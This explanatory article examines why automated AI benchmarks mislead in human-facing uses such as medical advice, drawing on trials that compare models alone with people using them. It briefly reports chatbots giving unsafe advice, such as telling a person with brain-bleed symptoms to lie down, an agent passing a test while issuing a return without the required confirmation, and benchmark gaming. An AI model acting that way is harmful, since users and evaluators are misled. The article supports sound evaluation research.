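# Automated AI benchmarks in human-facing settings: their limits and how to test with people

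## What an automated benchmark does and what it leaves out

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software runs on an AI system and then scores. People write the tasks and decide beforehand what counts as a good answer, but no one takes part during the test. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose between products. Regulators have begun to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help set accuracy requirements for high-risk systems and decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

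Many of these systems are used in human-facing settings, where the result depends on what a person tells the system, understands from it or does afterwards. These settings include health advice, tutoring, customer service and companionship. For example, someone might wake with a terrible headache and ask a chatbot what to take for it, without mentioning that the pain reached full force within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. A good chatbot might ask how the pain began and then advise going to hospital at once, but the person might still decide to lie down and wait.

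How that morning ends depends partly on things outside the chatbot's reply. The person may be unable to afford the hospital, or may have had two false alarms from the same chatbot last month. A sociotechnical effect is one that a system's output produces together with the people and institutions around it. These effects can also reach people who never used the system. If a popular chatbot sends everyone with a headache to the doctor, other patients wait longer for appointments, even though each reply may have been defensible.

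### The parts of one run

A run starts with an item, which is one question, case or job from the fixed set. For the headache, the item might be a paragraph about a 45-year-old whose pain came on in seconds, followed by a question about what to do. Software wraps the item in a prompt, the full text that goes into the system, often adding instructions such as "answer with a single letter". The system under test then produces an output. That system can be a bare language model or a finished product with hidden instructions, safety filters and a search tool. A score for the bare model may not hold for the product, which is what the person with the headache has on their phone. Finally, an automatic scorer marks the output, and the software averages the marks over all the items.

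In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and split the reasoning around a benchmark run into four parts: a phenomenon to be measured, a task that stands in for it, a metric, and a claim. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Software runs the task and computes the metric, but whoever reads the score has to infer the claim from it.

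Small design choices can change a benchmark score. In that review, 21.1% of the benchmarks require a structured output format, which can cause a model to make mistakes. A system might give the right advice about the headache and still be marked wrong because of a missing bracket. Minor changes in the wording of a prompt can also change results noticeably, according to work that Eriksson and colleagues cite.

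Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so a reader often cannot tell whether a two-point lead in average score is due to chance. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical method that in many cases estimates this uncertainty more precisely, and illustrated it with 22 models on three benchmarks.

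A single-run score also leaves out consistency. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, runs each task several times and reports pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. If a system completes a task in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Averaging over the tasks gives pass^k. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power). So the model was evidently dependable on some tasks and poor on others. The 61% average doesn't show which, so it is a poor guide to whether the model will complete one person's task on the first try.

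### Four common forms

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest form. The system picks a letter and the scorer compares it with a key. At least 40% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used multiple choice, and 81.3% relied at least partly on some form of exact matching. A multiple-choice question about a headache already includes the detail that points to the diagnosis, because the examiner who wrote the question knew the answer.

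In rubric marking, the system writes a free reply and a second language model, the LLM judge, marks it against a written list of criteria called a rubric. One criterion might award points for asking how fast the pain came on, and another might deduct points for recommending a painkiller and nothing else. This is much closer to how chatbots are normally used. But the judge has the whole reply and a list of what to look for, while a person in pain may read only two lines of the reply. LLM judges appeared in 17.1% of the reviewed benchmarks and human ratings in 13.0%. The review stops at 2024, and the share of LLM judges is probably higher now. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) discusses at length the dispute over whether LLM judges measure what they should.

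Agent tasks test systems that act through software tools, for example by booking or buying something. The scorer can ignore the agent's wording and check the final state. If the task was to get the person with the headache an urgent appointment, the scorer checks the clinic's calendar. The agent usually gets all the information it needs at the start, as Yao and colleagues observed of earlier benchmarks, so it doesn't have to ask anyone for missing details.

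τ-bench was built to fix that, and it is a good example of the fourth form, a conversation with a simulated user, which is a language model told to play the person. In one retail task, the model is told to be Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent cannot see these instructions and has to learn what she wants by talking to her. At the end, the software compares the shop's database with the single correct outcome (the bottle returned, nothing else changed) and searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Both checks must pass, or the task scores zero. τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

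Five human roles are at stake in all this: asking, understanding, deciding, judging and being affected. The forms treat the first four differently.

| Form | Asking | Understanding and deciding | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The item writer did it in advance | Absent | An answer key |
| Rubric marking | Usually a stored message | Absent | A language model imitates an expert marker |
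| Agent task with a check of the final state | A complete written instruction | Absent on the user's side | A comparison with the correct state |
| Conversation with a simulated user | A language model imitates the user | The same model imitates both | A state check or an LLM judge |

The table has no column for effects on people because an automated benchmark has no people in it to affect. Mei Davis has no real debts, and a simulated patient who ignores the warning comes to no harm.

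The fourth form recovers the most, but its simulated customers always know what they want, which real customers often don't. This is because a state check requires exactly one right ending. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote each instruction, tried it on an agent and rewrote it again until they were sure no ambiguity remained, running more than 40 trials of each retail task. This let them write that "subjective and noisy human judgments can be replaced" by a database comparison. They also concede that an agent can get full marks even if it breaks the shop's policy by issuing a return without asking for confirmation. How well a language model plays a customer has to be tested, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls such users unreliable proxies for people. The design allows such a test because, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out, researchers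 can replace the simulator with real people and leave the agent and the scorer unchanged.

### From a score to a claim about people

"This chatbot gives safe advice about headaches" is a claim about something nobody can observe directly, which social scientists call a construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe measurement as inferring a construct from things one can observe. This always takes assumptions, and they want people to state and test them before using the numbers. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and it has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree, to be argued from several kinds of evidence.

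Suppose a system scores 90% on 500 headache cases. An argument for construct validity would start with whether the cases include the vague messages people send or only textbook descriptions. Doctors could also mark the same replies to see whether their marks agree with the benchmark's. Predictive validity, which is narrower and harder to establish, is whether a score predicts the result that matters in use. Here that would mean that when people use the higher-scoring of two systems, more of those who need a hospital go to one, and fewer of the rest do. Even careful marking cannot show this, because the replies don't record whether people went to a hospital.

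Jacobs and Wallach give a medical example of how a sensible-looking stand-in can fail badly. US health systems used software to pick out the patients with the greatest care needs for extra care. Many such models used future care costs as the measure of need, since costs are recorded, unlike needs, and sicker people tend to cost more. But costs also depend on access to care. A study by Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy, and that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. A correct reply is a similar stand-in for a good result. It will work well for people who describe their symptoms fully and can act on what they read, and worse for everyone else, but the average score will not reflect this difference.

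A claim about people based on the 90% rests on two assumptions. The task assumption is that the test conversations resemble those in use, which can be checked against records of real conversations. The outcome assumption is that the scored output leads to the result that matters, which can be checked only with data on people's decisions or results. Benchmark papers seldom do much to check either. Of the papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures depend on reviewers' judgement, and agreement was moderate where two reviewers coded the same paper, but only large errors would change the overall conclusion.

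### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers according to what is being studied.

The capability layer covers the system and its parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. An evaluation at this layer might test whether the chatbot recommends hospital for a sudden severe headache. The human interaction layer covers the person using the system, including whether they understood the warning, whether the chatbot works as well for a poor reader as for a nurse, and whether they trust it too much. The systemic impact layer covers institutions, the economy and the natural environment, and would include a change in who goes to emergency departments. Each layer adds context that the previous one lacks, but evaluators can work on all three at once.

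Benchmarks belong to the capability layer, where they are the most common method. Weidinger and colleagues write that evaluation at the interaction layer "always requires human participants", because it studies human experience. By that rule, a conversation with a simulated user is still a capability test, even if it looks like interaction. In 2023, they considered simulated participants and judged the method too immature to support decisions about a system. Models have improved enormously since then, but the reason for the rule has not changed. A simulated reader can show what a reader might do with the warning, but finding out what readers actually do still requires studying them.

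Most of the existing safety evaluations of generative AI in a collection made in October 2023 were in the capability layer, and few were in the other two. The collection included only evaluations that its compilers and their reviewers knew of, so the proportions are rough. NIST (2025) has since run a pilot programme, ARIA, with a similar division. It combines model testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) with field testing, in which human testers use an application under realistic conditions.

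### Why automation prevails

There are good reasons to use automated benchmarks. Software can put 500 headache cases to a new version of a model every night, and developers can see by morning whether the previous day's change made the advice worse. No study with patients could be repeated that often. Weidinger and colleagues write that benchmarks are comparatively cheap and quick, give the same result when repeated (unless the company has updated the model without announcing it), and let different developers compare systems on equal terms.

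Automated benchmarks also avoid putting people at risk. People who rate AI output may have to read violent or abusive material, and experiments with users can expose them to the harm being studied. For example, it would be unethical to test whether a chatbot misses brain haemorrhages by letting it advise people who have one.

A human study is not automatically better evidence than a benchmark. Raters hired online have a financial reason to rush, and some use AI to do the work. Behavioural experiments often have few, unrepresentative participants, and a small study can miss a small effect that would matter across millions of users. Liao and Xiao (2023) call for far more evaluation with people in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, but they acknowledge that critics have faulted human ratings of generated text as unstandardised and hard to reproduce.

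NIST takes much the same view. In January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidelines for automated benchmarks. It called the benchmarks particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short, but added that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends them for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less for tasks that are subjective, changing or have a human in the loop. By these criteria, automated benchmarks suit a multiple-choice question about headaches better than a conversation with someone who has one.

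### Where the criticism comes from

Most of the arguments come from two older fields. One is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. In 2000 Mark Ackerman, who worked on software for groups, argued that there will always be a gap between what people need in a given situation and what a technical system can do, because human activity is flexible and nuanced while computing is "rigid and brittle". He thought researchers should study the gap and reduce its effects with partial solutions, stating the limits of each.

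Liao and Xiao applied this to language models. They rate each evaluation method on how closely it resembles the situation of use (context realism) and how well it captures what people there need (human requirement realism). Their example is a tool that summarises old messages to help the user write the next one. A standard benchmark compares the summary with a reference text, perhaps one that a journalist wrote for a news story, so it rates poorly on both scales. It does not measure whether the summary helps anyone reply. Field studies with real users rate best on both scales and cost the most. Simulated users fall in between. Liao and Xiao accept cheap methods for weeding out bad designs early or for a first academic paper on a new algorithm, but think it irresponsible for an organisation to release a system widely based on cheap methods alone.

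They also answer the objection that a benchmark should measure general abilities such as reasoning, much as an IQ test does, and leave the uses to others. They reply that educational researchers validate standardised tests by checking how well the results predict success in later life, so the comparison, if taken seriously, calls for evidence from use. This seems right for claims about people, but a developer who only wants to know whether a new model reasons better than the last one doesn't need that evidence.

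The other source is measurement theory, which grew up around psychological and educational testing and which Jacobs and Wallach brought to computer science through the debate over fair algorithms. Eriksson and colleagues gathered about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 that deal mainly with the shortcomings of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, including weak construct validity, neglect of the social setting, gaming, commercial pressure, and the habit of testing once and treating the result as permanent. Because they searched for criticism, the number of studies doesn't show how many benchmarks are bad. Individual cases are stronger evidence. One X-ray model seemed to detect collapsed lungs very accurately, until researchers noticed that it was picking up the chest drains doctors had already used to treat many of the patients. Another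 team compared clinical benchmarks with what medical practitioners said they needed from AI and found no benchmarks for the tasks practitioners wanted most urgently.

Standards bodies have now taken up some of this. In August 2026 NIST released a further draft for comment, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. It describes a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design its own assessment of a system's "real-world impact and outcomes".

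## Adding real users to the same test

The most direct way to check whether a benchmark score holds when people use the model is to test people on the same tasks. In a paired design, researchers give the tasks to the model alone, to people without the model, and to people who can use it, then score all three sets of answers against the same key.

Suppose a model scores 90% on its own, people score 40% without it, and people score 60% with it. People using the model score 30 points lower than the model alone, but 20 points higher than people without it. Someone reading a benchmark score mainly needs to know about the 30-point gap, while a health service deciding whether to offer the chatbot at all mainly needs to know about the 20-point gain.

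The tasks have to be the same for the scores to be comparable. Logs of real conversations are more natural, but they have no answer key, and people ask chatbots different things from what examiners ask. If a model did worse in the logs than on a benchmark, harder questions might fully explain the gap. Results also depend on what help people are allowed in the "without the model" condition. Some studies forbid all help, while others let people use whatever they normally would. Comparing a chatbot with a search engine is a harder and more realistic test than comparing it with unaided memory.

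### A trial with ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test medical advice. (Bean was also the lead author of the review of 445 benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each scenario until all three agreed on the right course of action from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their pooled lists became the answer key for the diagnoses.

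The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to treat each of up to two scenarios as if it were happening to them at home. The team randomly assigned them GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before answering) or no chatbot. The control group, which had no chatbot, could use anything they normally would. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

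Given the full scenarios and the same questions, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a success rate somewhat under one half. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. *Publisher Correction* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) later fixed the axis labels on one chart and changed no results.

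The fall from 95% to 34% probably overstates how much accuracy dropped once people were involved. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the key, with no penalty for wrong ones. People listed 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists five has more chances of a match. The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone picks one option, and it also matters more to a patient. The gap there was about 12 points on average, and for Llama 3 it was small enough to be due to chance. Even so, a chatbot that did far better than its users when tested alone didn't help them choose where to go, and that result doesn't depend on how the conditions were counted.

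The participants were also acting out scenarios, which removes the fear and urgency of real symptoms and might make people more or less careful. The researchers used scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they warn that results might differ for rare conditions.

### Where the right answers went

The researchers could trace the loss through the conversations. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. All three figures are well below the same models' scores when they were given the full scenario, so much of the loss happened before users made a decision. Command R+ had the lowest score of the three on its own and the highest in conversation, although the differences in conversation are within the margin of error.

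Bean and colleagues then read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message contained only part of the information needed. Seven of those people mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. Some people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

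The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number, although the study was British.

People then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models raised an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the suggestions would have been almost as accurate. Users got a mixture of good and bad advice with little to tell them which was which, so it would be unfair to say they ignored good advice. One user relied on the model's tone, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld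 a symptom and used it later to check the model's suggestions.

An ordinary medical benchmark would have given little warning of this. From MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, the researchers selected the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. They compared each model's score on the questions for each scenario with the score of the people who used that model, which gave 30 comparisons. The exam score was higher than the users' score in all 30 cases for conditions and in 26 for the course of action. That gap is unsurprising, but it is more worrying that exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' scores, so they didn't show where people would run into trouble. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

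Some of these exam scores are imprecise because they are based on few questions. Pneumonia had 40, but subarachnoid haemorrhage had only ten and tinnitus six. This noise would weaken any correlation that existed. Still, a developer with only MedQA results would have had no reason to expect a failure on this scale. The researchers also repeated the trial with simulated patients, whose results predicted the human results poorly.

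### Exam questions with a chatbot at hand

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran a similar comparison on ordinary exam questions, where the right answer is less open to dispute. After removing questions that they or other researchers had found faulty, they used 396 from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, covering physics, moral judgement and three levels of mathematics. For the main study, they recruited 650 people in the US through Prolific. Each person answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Including two pilots, the dataset has 7,336 conversations.

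The design was meant to imitate someone asking a chatbot their own question. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer. The website stopped them from copying and pasting the question, because a person with a real question usually has it only in their head. Some participants went straight to the chatbot, and others had to try each question themselves first.

The researchers measured the model-alone score in two ways. The letter-only method, common on public leaderboards, makes the model reply with a single letter. The free-text method gives it the question and the options, lets it answer freely, and has another model pick out the answer. Letter-only scores differed from users' scores by 21 percentage points on average, and free-text scores by 10. So about half of the gap between letter-only scores and users' scores came from the answer format.

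Letter-only scores often underestimated how well people would do with a model, whereas the test scores in the medical trial overestimated it. On elementary mathematics, Llama-3.1-8b scored 43% when it could give only a letter, but people using it scored 86%, so a leaderboard based on letter-only scores would have greatly understated the model's usefulness for that task.

The following table gives the free-text scores and those of participants who went straight to the chatbot, all in per cent.

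| Subject | People alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | People alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

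In mathematics, GPT-4o helped people a lot, though they still scored below the model alone. Their accuracy on high school questions rose from 41% to 70%. Among participants who tried each question first, 54% of wrong answers became right with the chatbot's help and only 10% of right answers became wrong. The comparison group probably explains part of the contrast with the medical trial, since people working alone in ChatBench couldn't use a search engine. The task was also easier to finish, because participants could match the chatbot's answer to one of four options, while those in the medical trial had to decide which of several suggested conditions to believe.

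Model-alone scores were no better at predicting which questions people would get right. Across questions, the correlation between free-text scores and users' scores was about 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of the shortfall is noise, because only a few people answered each question. But Chang and colleagues calculated that if users' accuracy had followed the same distribution as the model's, the correlation would still have been between 0.88 and 0.94. Adding information on how well people did alone raised the actual correlation to 0.63 at best.

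The gap between the two models also shrank. GPT-4o's free-text average was 25 points higher than Llama's, but its users were only 9 points ahead, or 5 if they had tried the question first. The benchmark ranked the models correctly, and GPT-4o's users did at least as well as Llama's in every subject. But its scores were a poor guide to how much the difference mattered. That could affect which model someone buys, for example if the smaller one can run on a phone. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) reports a similar result for models that look things up in a document collection. Two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), performed differently on their own, but the difference disappeared when people worked with them. In that study, people with a model also did better than the model alone.

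Conversations differed from the benchmark mostly because people asked different questions. Only 34% of conversations followed the benchmark's pattern, in which the user repeats the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right on its own but a user got wrong with its help. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so in most of them the user never had a correct answer to accept or reject. In most of the others, the model gave no clear answer, often because the user had left out something essential, such as a number in a mathematics problem. GPT-4o classified the conversations, so the percentages are approximate, but the pattern is strong.

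Sometimes a person's wording helped the model. Users got some questions right with a model that almost never answered them correctly alone, and in nearly half of these conversations the model had supplied the correct answer. In others, the user noticed the model's mistake, especially with Llama. This is how people using Llama could score 67% in physics when Llama alone scored 62% and people alone scored 46%.

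### Splitting the loss into parts

Knowing that people lose 60 points is less useful than knowing where they lose them, because some causes are things a better benchmark could include. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, go back to the data from the medical trial and try to divide up the loss. They treat the gap between a benchmark and real use as a sum:

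R_D(f) − R_B(f) = Σ Γ_a

Here R_B(f) is how well model f does on the benchmark, R_D(f) is how well it does in use, and Γ_a is the part of the difference that comes from assumption a. If an assumption holds in practice, its Γ should be near zero. For accuracy the difference is negative, but each part is easier to describe as a loss in percentage points.

These are either task assumptions, which researchers can check with conversation data, or outcome assumptions, which require data on what people do afterwards. The medical test of the model alone relied on two task assumptions: that a doctor writes the description and that all the information arrives in one message. Researchers can check these by testing whether prompts and replies from the test follow the same distribution as those from real use. An outcome assumption might be that the person acts on the model's answer or that a correct diagnosis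 leads to better care.

Raman and colleagues start from the benchmark version of the task and make it more realistic one step at a time.

| What they score | Relevant condition named | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to a doctor-written scenario | 95% | |
| The model's answer to a single patient-written message | 83% | 12 points |
| The model's answers over a whole conversation | 64% | 19 points |
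| The person's own final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The task assumptions account for 31 points (12 plus 19) and the outcome assumptions for the other 30. A benchmark built from real patients' messages and full conversations would have given a score of about 64%, which is much closer to the truth than 95% but still nearly twice what people achieved. The 19-point loss is a little odd, because a longer conversation gives people more chances to mention a symptom, and is worth checking on other data.

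The exact shares depend on the order of the steps, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. If they had switched to whole conversations before switching to patient-written messages, the 12 and the 19 might have been different, but they would still add up to 31 because the start and end points would be the same. The split between 31 and 30 also depends on order, because they leave the human decision until last.

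A simple calculation shows how much the order could matter. In the paper's order, about 67% of correct answers remain after the conversation (64 out of 95), and about 53% of those remain after the person's decision (34 out of 64). Suppose these rates stayed the same in any order. If people had made their decisions from the model's answers to the full doctor-written scenarios, about 50% would have been correct (53% of 95). With the same people and models, the loss attributed to their decisions would then be 45 points instead of 30, and switching to real conversations would lower the result by only about 16 more. In reality the rates would probably change, since a well-informed model might give clearer advice that people were more willing to follow.

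Raman and colleagues got the 30 points by subtracting 34 from 64, so the difference includes everything that happened between the conversation and the final answer. Some people may have disbelieved the model or missed the relevant line in a long reply, and others may have received two suggestions and written down only the wrong one. The scoring also changes, from whether a condition came up anywhere in the conversation to whether the person wrote it down. Because no one in the trial was ill, the 30 points don't measure whether a correct answer would have improved anyone's health.

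Raman and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration from one trial and don't expect the figures to hold elsewhere. They also acknowledge that some assumptions need both kinds of data. The exercise is still a good reason not to treat the gap between benchmarks and reality as one problem with one solution. Raman and colleagues propose a form for recording such assumptions alongside a benchmark.

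### Whether newer models close the gap

The main objection to these results is that the models are old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and both their study and ChatBench used GPT-4o as the strong model. AI has improved a lot since then, so the 34% figure can't be used as the success rate of people using a current chatbot. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users will benefit.

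More medical knowledge alone could not have closed the gap in naming conditions, because the models already named them correctly about 95% of the time when given the full scenario. A newer model would have to close it by asking about missing symptoms or by giving one clear recommendation instead of several guesses. Current models are plausibly better at both, but the evidence so far is mixed.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, asked questions before giving advice. For the tests, run in July 2026, doctors wrote four cases in which a patient opens with a vague, harmless-sounding message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and reveals the danger later. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply included self-care advice before the patient had answered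 any question. When the patient opened with chest pain, all three models started with emergency warnings and asked questions, so giving self-care advice too early depends on how alarming the first message sounds. Once the patient mentioned an unsafe plan, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 relevant combinations.

A short instruction to ask first reduced the 9 to 0, but the models still didn't always ask the right questions. In a case of vomiting where the patient turned out to have diabetes and had skipped insulin, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. Hua and colleagues ran each combination once and used scripted and simulated patients, so the test gives evidence about the models' habits but doesn't measure how often real people come to harm.

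Records from real users don't show the expected improvement either. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In all four countries, the share of health conversations with a high-risk answer rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. It then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The rise doesn't prove that the models got worse, because users weren't randomly assigned to models and people may bring more serious problems to a chatbot as they come to trust it. But it is a reason not to assume that each new model is safer in practice.

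Public data on people's chats with the newest models are scarce. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examines whether failures in an older collection of chats would persist today, but reports no comparable public data for those models. It instead has newer models answer the old messages, which leaves out how people's habits have changed.

In experiments with newer models, the results depend on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares beginners who had language models with beginners who had only the internet. On computer-based questions, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and people with models often came close to the models' own scores or beat them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 participants that used the leading mid-2025 models from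 three companies, reports a gap between benchmark results and practical usefulness. One possible reason is that practical work has many more steps a person can get wrong than answering a question on a screen.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help people use a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with a model got it right and none of the others did. Medical students know which findings to type in and can recognise a sensible answer, but a member of the public may not be able to do either.

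Better models also don't automatically make people better at spotting errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), more than 420 people worked with GPT-5-mini on tasks where the model alone was about 19 points more accurate than people. One form of assistance made people significantly more accurate when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. The best method for combining human and model answers beat the model alone by only 0.4 points, and the study was far too small to tell whether that difference was real. As models improve, this kind of overreliance does less harm on average because there are fewer errors to catch, but the remaining errors are likely to go unnoticed.

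People can also like a recent model's advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 572 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with no one. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give. There is no correct amount to give to charity, so we can't conclude much about medical accuracy from this result.

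The newer studies show that no fixed discount on benchmark scores would work in every case, because people sometimes do better with a model than the model does alone and sometimes get little from it. The objection that the tested models are old is valid for the 2024 numbers, but getting current numbers for health advice to the public would require repeating the medical trial with a current model, again with a control group that can search the internet.

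### Systems that ask the questions

If people leave out symptoms because they don't know what matters, the system can ask for them, as a doctor does. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that does this, which the researchers built after watching how people used language models for their own health questions. In a randomised comparison, participants who didn't know which chatbot they had rated it more helpful and relevant than a standard one. They were willing to wait several turns for an answer. But the paper's four studies had only 163 participants in total, and ratings don't show whether the answers were right.

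*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale, using a Google research chatbot of the same name that interviews people about their symptoms and lists possible diagnoses. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app completed at least one conversation with it about their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. The basic version was Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to keep to health topics and otherwise left to follow the user's lead. Two versions asked the standard questions that doctors learn, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse, and the other two chose their own questions.

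To check the diagnoses, the researchers asked participants what a healthcare provider had told them, either at the time or two weeks later. Of the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis, doctors evaluated 517 cases in detail. A list counted as accurate if the reported diagnosis was among its top five. All four interviewing versions beat the basic one, with accuracy about 28% higher on average. The difference between the doctors' standard questions and the model's own was not statistically significant (77.5% against 72.1%), so the gain seems to come from interviewing people at all rather than from a particular script.

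SymptomAI's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same transcripts, but the comparison is weakened because the doctors couldn't ask their own questions. The reported diagnoses may also contain errors, since the researchers received them second-hand. The participants were all Fitbit users, but accuracy was similar in a separate sample of 1,509 people from the general US population, at 72.6% against 77.7%.

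SymptomAI is encouraging about the first 31 points of the gap between model and user, because it shows that a system can recover information that users would not volunteer. It also shows this with real symptoms, which the ten-scenario trial could not. But Breda and colleagues scored the system's list, not the person's decision. The list corresponds to the 64% row in the decomposition by Raman and colleagues, and the remaining 30 points of the gap arise after that step. A person could get a good list of five possible causes and still not know whether to go to hospital. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people were better off for using one.

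*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes the use of AMIE, another conversational system that takes a patient's history, by patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although it had no access to medical records. The study tested whether such a system could work safely in a clinic, and the paper recommends larger comparative trials before anyone draws conclusions about effectiveness.

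Researchers can also train the user. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes P&P Care, a chatbot developed with patients and health workers in China. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Older people in the design workshops said they needed help just to start a conversation, so the team made video lessons of up to 30 seconds on how to begin, end and manage the time. In the trial, 2,113 people from 11 provinces used the chatbot, and a randomly chosen half took the lessons first.

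The main outcome was how well people understood their own health needs, which evaluators scored from the conversations. The score averaged 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The lessons helped people over 40 twice as much as younger people, but helped rural participants less than urban ones. So at least part of the difficulty comes from lacking skills that people can learn quickly, and a model's benchmark score doesn't measure whether its users have those skills.

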